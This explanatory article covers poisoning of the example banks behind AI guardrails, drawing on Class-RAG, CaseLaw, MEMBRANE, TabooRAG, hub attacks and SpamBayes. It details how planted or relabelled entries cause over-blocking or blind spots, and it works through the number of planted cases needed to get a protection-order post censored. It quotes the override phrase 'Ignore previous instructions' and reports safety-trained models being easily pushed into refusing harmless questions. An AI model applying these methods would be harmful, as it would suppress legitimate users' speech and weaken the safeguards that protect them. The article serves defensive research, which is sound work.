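# Poisoning and manipulation of the example banks behind AI guardrails

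## How guardrails use stored examples, and who can change them

A guardrail is a filter that checks what goes into or comes out of an AI system and blocks what breaks a policy. It usually sits between the user and a language model and checks both the user's requests and the model's answers. *Block denied topics to help remove harmful content*, part of the manual for the Bedrock Guardrails service from Amazon's cloud company, AWS, gives a typical example. A lender wants its AI assistant to avoid investment advice and cryptocurrencies, so customers who raise either topic get a standard refusal.

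Nobody can list every way of asking for investment advice, so many guardrails work from examples instead. An example bank is any stored set of labelled items that a filter compares inputs with, or that developers train it on, including lists of banned words or image fingerprints. Each item and its label together form an entry.

A guardrail that relies on stored examples is only as good as those examples. Anyone with write access, meaning the direct or indirect ability to add, relabel or remove examples, can therefore influence what the guardrail blocks. Poisoning is the deliberate use of that access to make the guardrail err in a way the attacker wants. It can cause over-blocking, where the guardrail blocks legitimate content, or create a blind spot, a kind of harmful content that the guardrail misses. *UniGuard* (2026), which presents a guardrail for chatbots and AI agents, lists among its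 ethical risks both missed cases, which let unsafe content or actions proceed, and false alarms, which can "suppress legitimate discussion".

### Four ways to use an example

The simplest method is to compare strings. AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations* describes a word filter that lets a customer list up to 10,000 words or short phrases and blocks any prompt or answer containing an exact match. Microsoft also offers blocklists, but *Custom categories*, a manual page for its Azure AI Content Safety service, recommends other tools for fast-moving incidents because a blocklist matches only exact text and no images. Images need near matching, so platforms use a perceptual hash, a short fingerprint that stays nearly the same when someone slightly alters the image. Meta's image banks are a large example. The reach of an exact text entry is easy to predict. It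 is small for a rare slur but large for an everyday word entered by mistake, which affects every message that contains it.

Exact matching misses paraphrases. To catch them, a guardrail can use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts or images so that similar items lie close together. When a prompt arrives, the software computes its embedding and finds its nearest neighbours, the stored entries whose embeddings are closest. The open-source prompt scanner *Vigil* prints these neighbours. In its sample scan, the prompt is "Ignore previous instructions", a common opening for attempts to override a model's orders. The stored copy of the same sentence is at a distance of 0.000003, effectively zero. "Ignore earlier instructions" is at 0.032, "Ignore prior instructions" at 0.045, and two other variants at about 0.071.

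The simplest rule blocks a prompt x whenever its distance d(x, e) from some entry e labelled harmful is below a threshold t. With t at 0.05, three of the five entries in the sample scan would count as matches, and with t at 0.1 all five would. Each entry therefore covers a small region around itself, including wordings that nobody has typed yet. This coverage makes the method appealing, but it also means one bad entry can block sentences its author never saw.

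Other rules count neighbours instead of measuring distance. *RAR* (Buonocore and Parimbelli, 2025) adds "negative documents", flagged texts that imitate harmful intent, to the database that a chatbot searches for its answers. An operator can then reject a query if, for example, two of the five nearest documents are flagged, or if any of the nearest three is. *Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) retrieves both safe and unsafe neighbours. The CaseLaw system in *Case as Judge* (2026) gives each stored case its own similarity threshold, so some cases can match less similar queries than others can.

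A guardrail can also put examples into a language model's prompt and leave the judgement to the model. NVIDIA's toolkit NeMo Guardrails works this way, according to the company's *Colang Architecture Guide*. The operator writes sample user messages and labels each with a short name for its intent. In the guide's example, a chatbot that answers questions about a US jobs report, "How much did the nonfarm payroll rise by?" is labelled "ask about headline numbers". When a real message comes in, the software finds the five closest samples, adds them to a prompt along with the conversation so far, and asks the model to name the new message's intent. That name can trigger a scripted response. A mislabelled sample does harm only if the search retrieves it, and even then the model may follow the other four, so its effect is harder to predict than that of an entry under a distance rule.

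The remaining method is to train a classifier on the examples. For its standard custom categories, Microsoft asks the customer for a name, a definition and between 50 and 5,000 positive samples. The customer can also include negative samples, up to a total of 10,000 samples of both kinds. Training can take several hours. Afterwards the classifier no longer uses the samples. What it learned is spread across its internal parameters, so nobody can directly read off which sample caused a given verdict, and deleting a bad sample changes nothing until someone retrains the model. The same holds for Rapid Response, a method of retraining a classifier on the jailbreaks it missed (a jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model do what its rules forbid). Chen and colleagues say that editing a lookup bank takes minutes to hours, while a typical retraining takes days to weeks. The speed of editing a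 lookup bank appeals to defenders, but it is just as useful to an attacker with write access.

### Who has write access

The operator, the organisation that runs the guardrail, has the most obvious access. AWS lets the operator set up at most 30 denied topics, each with a definition of up to 200 characters and up to five sample phrases, such as "Should I invest in gold?". Word lists can be longer, and the operator can type them in or upload them as a file. A colleague who prepares that file can therefore change what the guardrail blocks without logging in.

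Human reviewers also change the example bank by deciding labels and adding entries to correct mistakes. In Buonocore and Parimbelli's scheme, a moderator who finds the filter rejecting harmless queries can add or refine "positive documents", legitimate texts that make the filter more likely to accept such queries.

Users can change labels through reports and appeals, and some systems automatically collect their attacks. The clearest example was *Rebuff*, an open-source tool against prompt injection, the practice of smuggling instructions into a model's input. Its developers called it "self-hardening" (Pienaar and Anver, 2023). The application adds a canary word, a unique string that should never appear in an answer, to the hidden part of the prompt. If the string appears in the model's output, Rebuff treats this as a sign that the user has manipulated the model and stores an embedding of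 the user's input in a database of past attacks. Later inputs that resemble it then receive a high similarity score. Nobody has to approve the new entry, so anyone who deliberately makes the model leak the canary word can add an entry based on text they chose.

Rebuff never got beyond a prototype. According to AppSec Santa, a site that reviews security tools, the project has been archived since May 2025 and had its last release in January 2024. Vigil can also expand its own bank of examples, adding detected prompts once enough of its scanners agree, according to Help Net Security's *Vigil*. Requiring agreement keeps out some bad entries, but if enough scanners wrongly flag the same legitimate phrase, it becomes an entry and the lookup scanner will flag it too next time.

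Commercial guardrails collect examples from strangers on a far larger scale. Lakera, a security company, runs a public game called Gandalf in which players try to trick a model, and it has advertised threat intelligence that draws on 100,000 Gandalf attacks a day. This doesn't necessarily mean that every attack becomes an entry, and a sensible company would filter them first. The product now belongs to the security firm Check Point. Its *Introduction to AI Agent Security* describes a threat database that holds tens of millions of attack data points and grows by roughly 100,000 entries a day, drawn from public sources, the developer community and the company's own testers. The hosted version of the product also adapts to requests that customers report as misclassified.

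Outside suppliers also have write access, and Check Point is one to its customers. An operator who turns on AWS's profanity filter accepts a list that AWS "continually" updates. *Vigil*'s developer publishes ready-made sets of jailbreak embeddings that operators can download. In both cases, the operator chooses the supplier once and then accepts whatever entries it provides.

Generator models, language models that write examples for a bank or training set, are the newest contributors. Microsoft runs each customer's samples through a language model to enlarge the training set, so the classifier learns from sentences that the customer did not write. Buonocore and Parimbelli used a version of DeepSeek R1 with its refusals removed to write a negative document for each of 98 subtopics. Some of the training data for *UniGuard* also comes from an uncensored model. Both projects used such models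 because ordinary ones tend to refuse to write harmful examples. If a generator model produces a skewed sample of harmful requests, it can repeat that skew in thousands of entries.

The security nonprofit OWASP gives a similar list for embedding databases in general. According to its *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, poisoned data can come from insiders, prompts, the initial seeding of the database and unverified data providers.

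An attacker who controls an entry's text does not always control its label. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, treats this as a separate limit on the attacker. In its malware example, anyone can submit a file to a platform that collects threats, but the label comes from antivirus signatures or some other outside method. A Rebuff user was in much the same position, since everything in the store counted as an attack. Such a user could cause over-blocking by getting text close to ordinary requests into the store, but could not open a blind spot, because one more attack entry never makes a similar prompt look safer. A bank that also holds entries labelled safe is vulnerable to both problems, because enough safe entries placed near a harmful query can push the flagged ones out of the top results.

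### Attack, error and policy

It is rarely possible to tell from a bank's contents why an entry is there. AWS suggests using its word filter for competitors' names, among other things. If a software company's support assistant refuses every message that mentions a certain rival, the company may have decided that the assistant should not discuss that rival. But an employee may instead have pasted the wrong spreadsheet column into the upload file, or an intruder may have added the name so that customers who wanted to switch products could get no help. The entry and the guardrail's behaviour would be the same in all three cases.

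The sources disagree about how much of this to call poisoning. OWASP includes unintentional contamination, while Vassilev and colleagues leave flaws without an adversary out of their taxonomy. The narrower usage is more helpful here because the remedies differ. After an attack, the operator has to find and close the route by which the entry came in, or the attacker will use it again. An honest error needs a correction and perhaps a better form. For instance, AWS tells customers not to define a topic by its exceptions, as in "All contents except medical information", a mistake that even a careful person might make. Deliberate skew by the operator is harder to fix because the person who can remove the entry is the one who wanted it. Any correction has to come from outside, from users who complain or a body that can overrule the operator.

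Telling these apart requires a record of who wrote each entry, when and why. OWASP recommends access controls, checks on data sources and tamper-proof retrieval logs. A retrieval log shows which entry caused a refusal, but not who added it.

Attackers and defenders can even use the same technique. Buonocore and Parimbelli recount that Shafran and colleagues showed in 2024 that a single crafted "blocker document" in a chatbot's database could make the chatbot refuse to answer certain questions. RAR uses the same effect to block questions that the operator wants refused.

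### Measuring the damage

A filter's false positive rate is the share of legitimate inputs it blocks, and its false negative rate is the share of harmful inputs it lets through. Lowering one tends to raise the other. Buonocore and Parimbelli tested their filter on safe questions and a held-out part of HarmfulQA, a collection of 1,960 potentially harmful questions. With strict thresholds, the filter let through 11.2% of the unsafe queries and blocked about 26% of the safe ones. For comparison, they also tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, with only its built-in refusals. It let through 30.6% of the unsafe queries but refused fewer than 7% of the safe ones.

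Few businesses could tolerate a false positive rate of 26%, and much smaller changes matter at scale. If a service receives a million legitimate requests a day, a guardrail with a false positive rate of 0.5% blocks 5,000 of them. If poisoning raises the rate to 1.5%, overall accuracy changes by only one percentage point, but the guardrail blocks 10,000 more legitimate requests every day.

The average can also hide where the damage falls. If all 10,000 extra refusals hit one topic or dialect that makes up 2% of the traffic, at least half of that group's 20,000 requests are now refused, while everyone else notices nothing. Blind spots are even harder to see in the totals. If a service receives 1,000 harmful requests a day and ten are of one kind, a filter that misses all ten has a false negative rate at most one percentage point higher than before. Vassilev and colleagues likewise report that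 attacks that degrade a whole model usually show up in its standard performance metrics, but attacks on a few chosen targets are "notoriously challenging to defend against".

Researchers usually express the attacker's effort as a poisoning rate, the share of all entries or training samples that the attacker controls. One bad sample is a rate of 2% among 50, the minimum Microsoft requires, and 0.01% among 10,000. The rate is much more informative for a trained classifier, in which all the samples shape the same parameters, than for a lookup system, which consults only the nearest entries. If the entry closest to a request in a lookup system is a bad one, even ten million good entries offer little protection.

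The next eight cases range from spam filters to police cartoons, and the same four questions apply to each. Who could write to the bank, and did they control the label as well as the content? Did one entry affect a single filter, or every organisation that copied the list? How did anyone notice the error, given that blocked users often aren't told why and nobody is alerted when a filter misses something? And how did the people responsible undo it? Deleting the entry may be enough in a lookup system, but a trained classifier needs retraining, and a copy held by another company stays in use until that company removes it too.

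## Class-RAG and CaseLaw: guardrails that look up similar examples

Class-RAG, which Meta's generative AI group published in 2024, set the pattern for guardrails that look up labelled examples before judging a prompt. Its developers wanted to close gaps in a filter by adding entries instead of retraining a model each time. CaseLaw, a later system from the Chinese social platform Xiaohongshu, decides by a vote among its stored cases instead of leaving the final decision to a language model, so a bad entry can affect the two systems differently.

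### How Class-RAG reaches a verdict

When a prompt comes in, the software computes its embedding and fetches the two nearest entries from each of two libraries, one of safe prompts and one of unsafe prompts. Each entry contains a prompt, its embedding, its label and a short explanation of the label. The software then gives the four entries and the new prompt to a language model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 that Meta trained further for this task. The model produces a single word, and the guardrail's score is the probability that this word is "unsafe".

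Chen and colleagues built the libraries from CoPro, a public collection of harmful prompts paired with harmless rewrites. For each concept, they sorted the prompts into clusters and kept the prompt at the centre of each cluster, which left 3,484 safe and 3,566 unsafe entries. A larger Llama model wrote the explanations.

Adding entries can greatly improve the guardrail. On I2P++, a set of prompts unlike those in CoPro, it initially scored 0.229 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The developers raised the score to 0.791 without retraining the classifier, by adding 1,691 entries drawn partly from the same kind of prompts.

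Some of Meta's entries look wrong even without tampering. The sentence "the surgeon's steady hand guides the scalpel, performing delicate surgery" is in the unsafe library, with an explanation that it may trigger or glorify self-harm. A near copy, in which the hand is "confident" and the surgery "precise", is in the safe library. A user who asks for a picture of an operation could therefore get either verdict, depending on the adjectives in the prompt. Another entry, about a "weathered graybeard" telling tales of his youth, is labeled unsafe with the explanation "fail to query metagen", which looks like an error message from the software that should have written the explanation. In the paper's sample, testers garbled a prompt about a clock tower by inserting spaces, and the search fetched this entry and three others, none of them related to clock towers.

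Class-RAG retrieves two entries from each library, which limits one kind of attack. Planted safe entries can only displace other safe entries, so the two nearest unsafe ones always reach the model. In a single mixed library, planted safe entries could displace the unsafe ones too. But an attacker needs only two well-placed entries to control one side of the comparison, however large the library is. The entries' explanations also go into the prompt, and Chen and colleagues list prompt injection among the system's possible weaknesses.

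### What happens when the labels are wrong

Chen and colleagues also measured how closely the model follows its examples. They reversed every label in the library, removed the explanations and ran the test prompts again. The model's answer changed from "safe" to "unsafe" for 8,142 of 8,184 safe prompts (99.49%), but from "unsafe" to "safe" for only 1,115 of 9,076 unsafe prompts (12.29%).

The developers attribute the gap to the base model's safety training. They say Llama 3 had learned to avoid harmful responses and had "memorized unsafe content", so it could recognise a dangerous prompt even when every example indicated it was safe. That is plausible, but they didn't repeat the test with a base model that lacked safety training. Small models may also resist reversed labels in general. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports tests of a similar Llama model on eight ordinary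 classification tasks, such as telling positive reviews from negative ones. With eight wrongly labelled examples in the prompt, average accuracy fell from 69.5% to 52.8%, but the model never properly adopted the reversed meanings. This could help explain why the guardrail kept flagging unsafe prompts, but not why it also flagged nearly all the safe ones.

Reversing every label gives an upper bound on what relabelling can do, but it isn't a realistic attack because someone would have to change all 7,050 entries, and the operator would notice within minutes that the guardrail was blocking almost everything. If only a few entries were mislabelled, most prompts would still retrieve four correctly labelled ones.

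*MEMBRANE* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test closer to a real attack. Its guardrail also retrieves stored examples and lets a language model decide, but each entry describes both an attack and the harmless requests that resemble it. Before the decision, another call to the model discards retrieved entries that don't apply. The researchers made 10% or 20% of the memory malicious. In one version, the attacker could only influence the feedback from which the system writes its own entries, while in the other, the attacker wrote entries directly into the memory.

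| Malicious entries | False positive rate when the attacker seeks over-blocking | False negative rate when the attacker seeks a blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 2.1% |
| 10%, through feedback | 10.8% | 2.1% |
| 20%, through feedback | 15.4% | 2.5% |
| 10%, written directly | 22.1% | 1.2% |
| 20%, written directly | 32.1% | 2.1% |
| 20%, written directly, with low weight | 10.8% | 2.1% |

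With direct access to a fifth of the memory, the attacker tripled the false positive rate but created no blind spot. Attempts to create one mostly caused more refusals. With 20% poisoning through feedback, the false positive rate in that experiment rose from 5.0% to 9.2%. This is the same lopsided pattern as in Meta's test, at a far more realistic level of poisoning. An important limit is that Choi and colleagues did not test an attacker who also knows the guardrail's instructions and writes the "harmless" half of an entry to exploit them.

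The last row of the table shows their defence. The search ranks entries by similarity multiplied by a weight, which is 1 for vetted entries and 0.1 for unvetted ones. On the system's scale, identical texts have a similarity of 1 and completely unrelated texts about 0.5, so an unvetted entry that matches the prompt perfectly scores 0.1, well below a vetted entry on some other subject. In practice, this quarantines unvetted entries. It stopped the attack completely, but it would also keep a legitimate emergency fix out of use until someone had checked it, and quick fixes are the main reason to have a lookup bank.

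Even without poisoning, learning made this guardrail stricter. When Choi and colleagues let it learn from live streams of attacks that were new to it, the false positive rate rose on 11 of 12 streams. In the worst case, a stream of tasks for AI agents that used persuasion, it rose from 5.1% to 17.0%, while the false negative rate fell from 73.9% to 34.5%. A rise in refusals after an update therefore doesn't by itself show that someone has poisoned the bank.

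### CaseLaw counts votes

CaseLaw filters posts on a social network rather than a chatbot's traffic. Its developers built it for posts about antagonism between men and women, which the platform rates as safe, low risk, mid-risk or high risk. They also tested it on CoPro, where it beat Class-RAG by about five percentage points in both precision and recall.

A model called NoteCap reduces any text, pictures, video and speech in a post to a short structured text with the main claim, the topic, the type of expression and the most suspicious phrases in their original wording. The software computes an embedding of that text and finds the 16 nearest cases in a library of 40,000. Each of these cases counts as one vote for its label if the post meets that case's similarity threshold.

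Let sᵢ be the similarity between the post and case i, and τᵢ the threshold stored with that case. Case i votes only if sᵢ ≥ τᵢ. If n(ℓ) is the number of eligible cases among the 16 with label ℓ, the verdict is the label with the largest n(ℓ). If two labels tie, the one whose cases are on average more similar to the post wins. If no case reaches its threshold, the post goes to a human moderator.

CaseLaw has no language model to check the result of the vote, so it lacks the protection that Class-RAG got from its base model. Votes for "safe" and "high risk" count equally. Someone who can plant cases and choose their labels can therefore make CaseLaw miss harmful content as easily as they can make it block harmless content.

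Suppose a post explains how to apply for a protection order against a violent husband. All 16 neighbours are eligible, with 11 labelled safe and 5 labelled high risk, so the post stays up. An attacker then plants high-risk cases that closely resemble the post. Each one enters the top 16, adds a vote for high risk and pushes out the furthest case. The number of planted cases the attacker needs depends on the labels of the cases they push out. The table gives the votes for safe first.

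| Planted cases | Only safe cases drop out | The old high-risk cases drop out first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11–5 | 11–5 |
| 3 | 8–8 | 11–5 |
| 4 | 7–9 | 11–5 |
| 5 | 6–10 | 11–5 |
| 8 | 3–13 | 8–8 |
| 9 | 2–14 | 7–9 |

The attacker needs four planted cases if the safe cases were further from the post than the old high-risk ones. If the old high-risk cases were further away, the attacker needs nine, because the first five only replace those cases. Three or eight planted cases, respectively, produce a tie, which may already be enough because planted cases very close to the post raise the average similarity on their side.

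Using four labels can narrow the margin further. With 6 votes for safe, 4 for low risk, 3 for mid-risk and 3 for high risk, the post counts as safe even though ten of the 16 cases have a risk label. If one planted low-risk case displaces a safe one, safe and low risk tie at 5 votes each.

### How many bad entries a vote can absorb

If the winning label leads its closest rival by L votes, one inserted case can reduce that lead by at most two, by adding a vote for the rival and removing one from the winner. After m insertions the lead is still at least L − 2m, so the verdict cannot change if L is greater than 2m. In the example the lead is 6, so two planted cases cannot change the verdict, but three could produce a tie.

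The same limit applies to relabelling a case, which moves one vote from one side to the other. It also applies to deleting a case, because the 17th nearest case then takes its place and may vote for the other side.

*Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2020) proves essentially this result for nearest-neighbour classifiers in general. Its certificate covers any mixture of up to ⌈(L + t)/2⌉ − 1 added, changed and removed entries. The brackets mean rounding up, and t is 1 if the rule for ties favours the current winner and 0 otherwise. For a lead L of 6, this gives two entries, or three with a favourable rule. Only the lower number applies to CaseLaw, because Jia and colleagues assume a fixed ranking of labels for ties, whereas CaseLaw uses similarity, which an attacker can influence.

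They also compared nearest-neighbour voting with defences that train many classifiers on different parts of the data and let those vote. One bad example can corrupt several of those classifiers, but it corrupts only one voter in a nearest-neighbour vote. With 1,000 poisoned examples in a collection of handwritten digits, the accuracy they could guarantee with nearest-neighbour voting was 22.9% higher than with one such defence and 40.8% higher than with another.

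CaseLaw can't tolerate anywhere near 1,000 bad cases. Jia and colleagues got that result with a version in which every entry within a fixed radius votes, so a lead can run into the thousands. With 16 neighbours, the largest possible lead is 16, and even then the verdict is guaranteed to withstand only seven bad cases. Eight, or 0.02% of a library of 40,000, could turn a unanimous vote into a tie. Letting 24 cases vote would raise the guarantee from seven to eleven. *Case as Judge* reports that going from 16 to 24 changed accuracy by no more than two percentage points, so the extra margin would take some computing time but have little effect on accuracy.

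The certificate guarantees only that a verdict will stay the same, so a wrong verdict can be certified too. It is still useful day to day because the lead is known for every post, so an operator could send posts with a lead of two or less to a moderator and handle the clearer ones automatically.

### When one entry reaches many inputs

The attack on the post about protection orders would not affect most posts on the platform. A planted case can vote only when it is among the 16 nearest and reaches its threshold, so it would not affect posts about football or cooking. A few bad entries may also be unable to overturn several verdicts at once. In a two-input example from Jia and colleagues, three bad entries can change the verdict on either input, but not on both at once.

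Poisoned samples can change how a retrained classifier treats inputs that don't resemble them. *Rapid Poison* (2026) reports an attack on a classifier retrained on collected jailbreaks. With 1% of the training samples poisoned, the classifier blocked every multiple-choice question, whatever the subject.

Lookup systems have their own exception, the hub, which is a point in a space with many dimensions that is close to a surprisingly large number of others. Hubs arise by accident, but an attacker can also make one. In *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024) used 100 sample captions to compute a slight change to a single picture that preserved its visible content, then added the picture to a collection of 5,000. In a text search, the altered picture came first for more than 21,000 of 25,000 captions, compared with 102 for the most frequent natural hub.

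The altered picture worked so well because the search compared captions with pictures. The search's embedding model places captions close to other captions and pictures close to other pictures, with a gap between the two groups. A picture's similarity to its own caption averaged only 0.311. The altered picture crossed part of the gap, and its similarity to all captions averaged 0.392, so it outranked the correct picture for almost every caption.

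Searches within one medium were much harder to attack. When Zhang and colleagues searched for pictures with other pictures, the hub came first for only about 5% of queries with the two most accurate models. It appeared among the first ten for around 90%, but the collection had only 200 pictures, so ten places covered 5% of it. That result is weak evidence about a system that takes votes from the 16 nearest of 40,000 cases, which is only 0.04% of them.

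Text retrieval can also be poisoned. *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (2023) describes attacks that succeeded on more than half of all queries with at most 500 planted passages, less than 0.02% of the collection. In *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (2024), ten crafted passages in a database of the Harry Potter books turned up for 65% of questions about the books, compared with 5% for the same message in ordinary wording. Zhang and colleagues point out that such passages tend to contain gibberish, so a moderator who reads new entries has a fair chance of noticing them.

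A hub's effect depends on the decision rule. If a guardrail rejects a prompt whenever the nearest entry has a harmful label, one successful hub could shut down most of the service. In Class-RAG, a hub would take one of the two unsafe places in many prompts, but the model would still receive the other three entries. In CaseLaw, it would count as one vote, and only for posts that reached the hub's threshold. Because NoteCap turns everything into text first, an attacker also has no gap between pictures and words to exploit.

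An attacker who wants to silence a particular discussion can limit a hub to that topic. Zhang and colleagues made hubs for groups of related captions. These hubs ranked first for every caption in their group but for only 8.6% of all captions. A known countermeasure lowers the scores of items that are unusually close to a large set of typical queries. It cut the general hub's share of first-place results from 85.1% to zero. The single-topic hubs still ranked first for 95.3% of their targets, because few of the typical queries concerned those topics.

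In *Adversarial Hubness Detector*, Habler, Narajala and colleagues (2026) therefore search for hubs within each topic as well as across the whole database. Their open-source scanner runs many sample queries, counts how often each entry appears in the results and checks whether those queries have anything in common. They report that a normal entry appears in 2–5% of searches and a planted hub in 20–50% or more. When limited to flagging 0.2% of entries, the scanner found 90% of the planted hubs, and at 0.4% it found all of them. The scans by topic caught every targeted hub that the general scan had missed.

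In CaseLaw's library, 0.2% would be 80 cases, which a moderator could read in a day. But the scanner would not find the cases planted around the post about protection orders, because they are ordinary texts that turn up for a few similar posts, as legitimate cases do.

### How CaseLaw controls its library

CaseLaw has no defence designed specifically against poisoning, but several of its quality controls would get in an attacker's way.

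The system's most direct defence is the way it sets thresholds. Before a case enters the library, the developers try different thresholds for it on a validation set of 5,000 posts and measure how many harmful posts the system catches and how many safe ones it wrongly flags. A planted high-risk case that matched many kinds of harmless posts would increase the wrong flags and receive a strict threshold, so it could rarely vote. This should work well against such hubs, but it helps less when a planted case targets a rare subject. If one post in a thousand concerns protection orders, the validation set contains about five of them, and a case that causes errors only on those posts will hardly affect the totals.

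The developers also keep the number of cases per label roughly equal. They tested an unbalanced library of the same size, in which the most common label had eight times as many cases as the least common one. The overall score fell from 83.8 to 69.3 out of 100, and the share of posts that the system recognised for its weakest label fell from 76.6% to 51.4%. Although the test involved no attacker, it shows what flooding the library with one label would do. Counting the cases per label would reveal such flooding, but nine planted cases would barely change the balance of a library of 40,000.

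Limits on near-duplicates more directly address an attacker's ability to win the vote by planting several cases. *Case as Judge* warns that many nearly identical cases can "overwhelm a vote", and in its tests the overall score dropped to 69.5 when three quarters of the library were near-duplicates. Under such limits, an attacker who wants four to nine votes on the same post has to plant cases that are similar enough to the post to be its neighbours but different enough from each other to pass as separate cases. This is more work than pasting in one text nine times, but still possible, particularly with a language model to write the variations.

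New cases come from the platform's own moderation logs, so users supply the content, and the system and its moderators supply the labels. Moderators check a sample from each batch, and the batch may enter the library if they agree with at least 95% of the labels. This check works for honest mistakes, which are usually scattered, but it can miss deliberate ones concentrated among similar cases.

If a batch of 1,000 cases includes nine with false labels and moderators check 100 of the cases, they will see about one of the nine on average. Even if they found five, agreement would be 95%, which is enough for the batch to pass. They would presumably correct the ones they saw, but the others would become precedents. Wrong verdicts could also become precedents without an attacker, if CaseLaw misjudges a certain kind of post and the sample doesn't include it. Each wrong verdict would then count toward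 the decision on the next such post.

### Moving the boundary of contested speech

A platform can also move the boundary on purpose, and CaseLaw was designed largely to make this easy. To test it, its developers simulated a policy change that relabeled 10,000 of 50,000 posts but left their text the same. They updated the labels of the affected cases without changing the models. In their tests, CaseLaw's average precision fell only slightly, from 84.6% to 82.9%, while Class-RAG's fell from 79.5% to 66.0%.

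The new policy was more lenient because it consisted of exemptions. Legal information and advice on avoiding risks became acceptable, but only if the post did not connect them with real events, social phenomena or public controversies. A factual account of one person's behaviour became acceptable if it did not generalise to a wider group. Under these rules, a guide to protection orders may be acceptable on its own but count as risky if it mentions a case in the news. In one of the paper's sample posts, a woman warns others about abusers and says that her partner slapped her until her nose bled. She also asks a question about "all men", and that sentence alone could disqualify her post from the exemption.

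Every platform has to draw such lines somewhere, and reasonable people disagree about where. CaseLaw makes the lines easier to move. When the rules change, moderators find the affected cases using a similarity search and keywords for the main people or subjects, then edit the labels. The same search could find every case about a particular company, official or protest. Editing the labels requires no retraining and leaves the models unchanged, so an auditor who examined only the models would find no difference.

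The library's developers store successive versions of the labels and lists of the cases that each revision affected, and each case includes a written rationale. Someone inside the company could use these records to reconstruct what happened. They would help users only if the company published them or gave an outside body access.

### Planted documents that trigger refusals

Chatbots that search a database for their answers can suffer a similar attack even if the database wasn't meant to be a filter. Buonocore and Parimbelli plant text as a defence, using the flagged "negative documents" described earlier. These documents don't need dangerous details because they only have to resemble the intent behind a harmful question. Putting this filter in front of Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced the share of unsafe questions that got through from 30.6% to 9.2%, but the combination also rejected 28% of safe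 questions.

*When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents TabooRAG, an attack that adds one document to a database to make a chatbot refuse one harmless question. The document invents a danger around the question's subject, such as a court order that would make naming someone look illegal, and the model's safety training then leads it to refuse. The document contains no hidden commands. The attacker can prepare it with a different model and doesn't need access to the target chatbot.

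Across nine language models and three sets of questions, the attack succeeded 62.1% of the time on average, even after a filter had screened new uploads for hidden instructions. The best earlier method in each test averaged 37.1%. Documents that Li and colleagues prepared with the small Llama 3 model made OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.2 refuse 83.3% of the questions in one set. They attribute this to similarities between different companies' safety rules, so that text that triggers a refusal in one model tends to trigger one in others. The result also fits those for Class-RAG and MEMBRANE, where a safety-trained model was much easier to push towards refusing than towards allowing.

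The attack needs a separate document for every question, so it suits someone who wants to suppress a few particular answers. The documents are hard to filter out by checking whether they are believable. When Li and colleagues tested such a check, 96.3% of them passed. Without the invented names, dates and events, only 14.8% passed, and the attack mostly failed. Unlike the entries in a guardrail's library, these documents have no label, so an operator who looks for entries marked as harmful won't find them.

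## SpamBayes: a spam filter trained on mail its attackers sent

Making a filter reject harmless content by feeding it bad examples is a technique older than chatbots. Researchers developed it against email filters, which learn from the mail people receive, and anyone can send mail. One target was SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter with more than 700,000 downloads by 2008. That year, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* that controlling 1% of its training messages was enough to make it misclassify more than a third of legitimate mail.

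### How SpamBayes scores a message

SpamBayes sorts mail into spam, legitimate mail (or "ham") and a middle category called "unsure". It splits each training message into words and counts how many spam and legitimate messages contain each word. The scoring formula comes from Robinson, in *A Statistical Approach to the Spam Problem*. Let b(w) be the share of spam messages that contain the word w, and g(w) the share of legitimate messages that do. The word's raw score is

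p(w) = b(w) / (b(w) + g(w)).

It runs from 0 for a word found only in legitimate mail to 1 for a word found only in spam. A word seen once, in a single spam message, would score 1, which is far too confident. Robinson therefore pulls the scores of rare words towards a neutral value x:

f(w) = (s·x + n·p(w)) / (s + n).

Here n is the number of training messages that contain the word, and s is the weight of the neutral value. Robinson suggests starting with s = 1 and x = 0.5.

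Suppose a council's filter has learned from 1,000 spam and 1,000 legitimate messages. The word "tender" appears in 20 of the legitimate messages and 2 of the spam. Its p is therefore 0.002 / 0.022, or 0.091, and its f is (0.5 + 22 × 0.091) / 23, or 0.11. "Halvorsen", the name of a building firm, appears in two legitimate messages and no spam. An attacker sends messages containing both words, and the filter learns these messages as spam.

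| Planted messages | Score of "tender" | Score of "Halvorsen" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.27 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 0.52 | 0.89 |

Twenty planted messages are 1% of the training set. SpamBayes ignores words that score between 0.4 and 0.6, so "tender" no longer counts in a message's favour. The firm's name is now strong evidence of spam. The scores of rare words are the easiest to change because there are few legitimate messages containing them to outweigh the planted ones, and names of companies and people are often rare.

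To judge a new message, the filter takes up to 150 words whose scores are furthest from 0.5 and runs two statistical tests, one sensitive to legitimate words and the other to spam words. It combines the results into a score between 0 and 1. By default, it labels a message legitimate if the score is at most 0.15, spam if it is above 0.9 and unsure if it is in between. A message with strong evidence on both sides scores near 0.5, and Robinson gives the example of a friend forwarding a spam message while discussing spam.

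This kind of counting can go wrong without an attacker. According to SpamBayes' *Background Reading*, several people trained the filter on current spam and old legitimate mail, and it quickly learned that any message dated 2001 was legitimate.

### An attacker who can't choose the label

Nelson and colleagues put two limits on their attacker. The attacker could write anything in the body of a message but not in its headers, and the attacker's messages always entered the training set as spam. The second limit is realistic, because an organisation that retrains every week on all its mail will include the attacker's messages, and an employee who labels mail by hand will correctly mark them as spam, so checking the labels doesn't help. The second limit also applies to anyone attacking Rapid Response, the classifier retrained on the jailbreaks it missed.

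As with Rebuff, an attacker under this limit can cause over-blocking but can't train the filter to let spam through. A spammer may still benefit, because if the filter blocks enough legitimate mail, the victim will turn it off or search the spam folder, and will see the advertisements either way. Another attacker may want to block a particular message. Nelson and colleagues give the example of a contractor who wants to keep rival bids from reaching a client.

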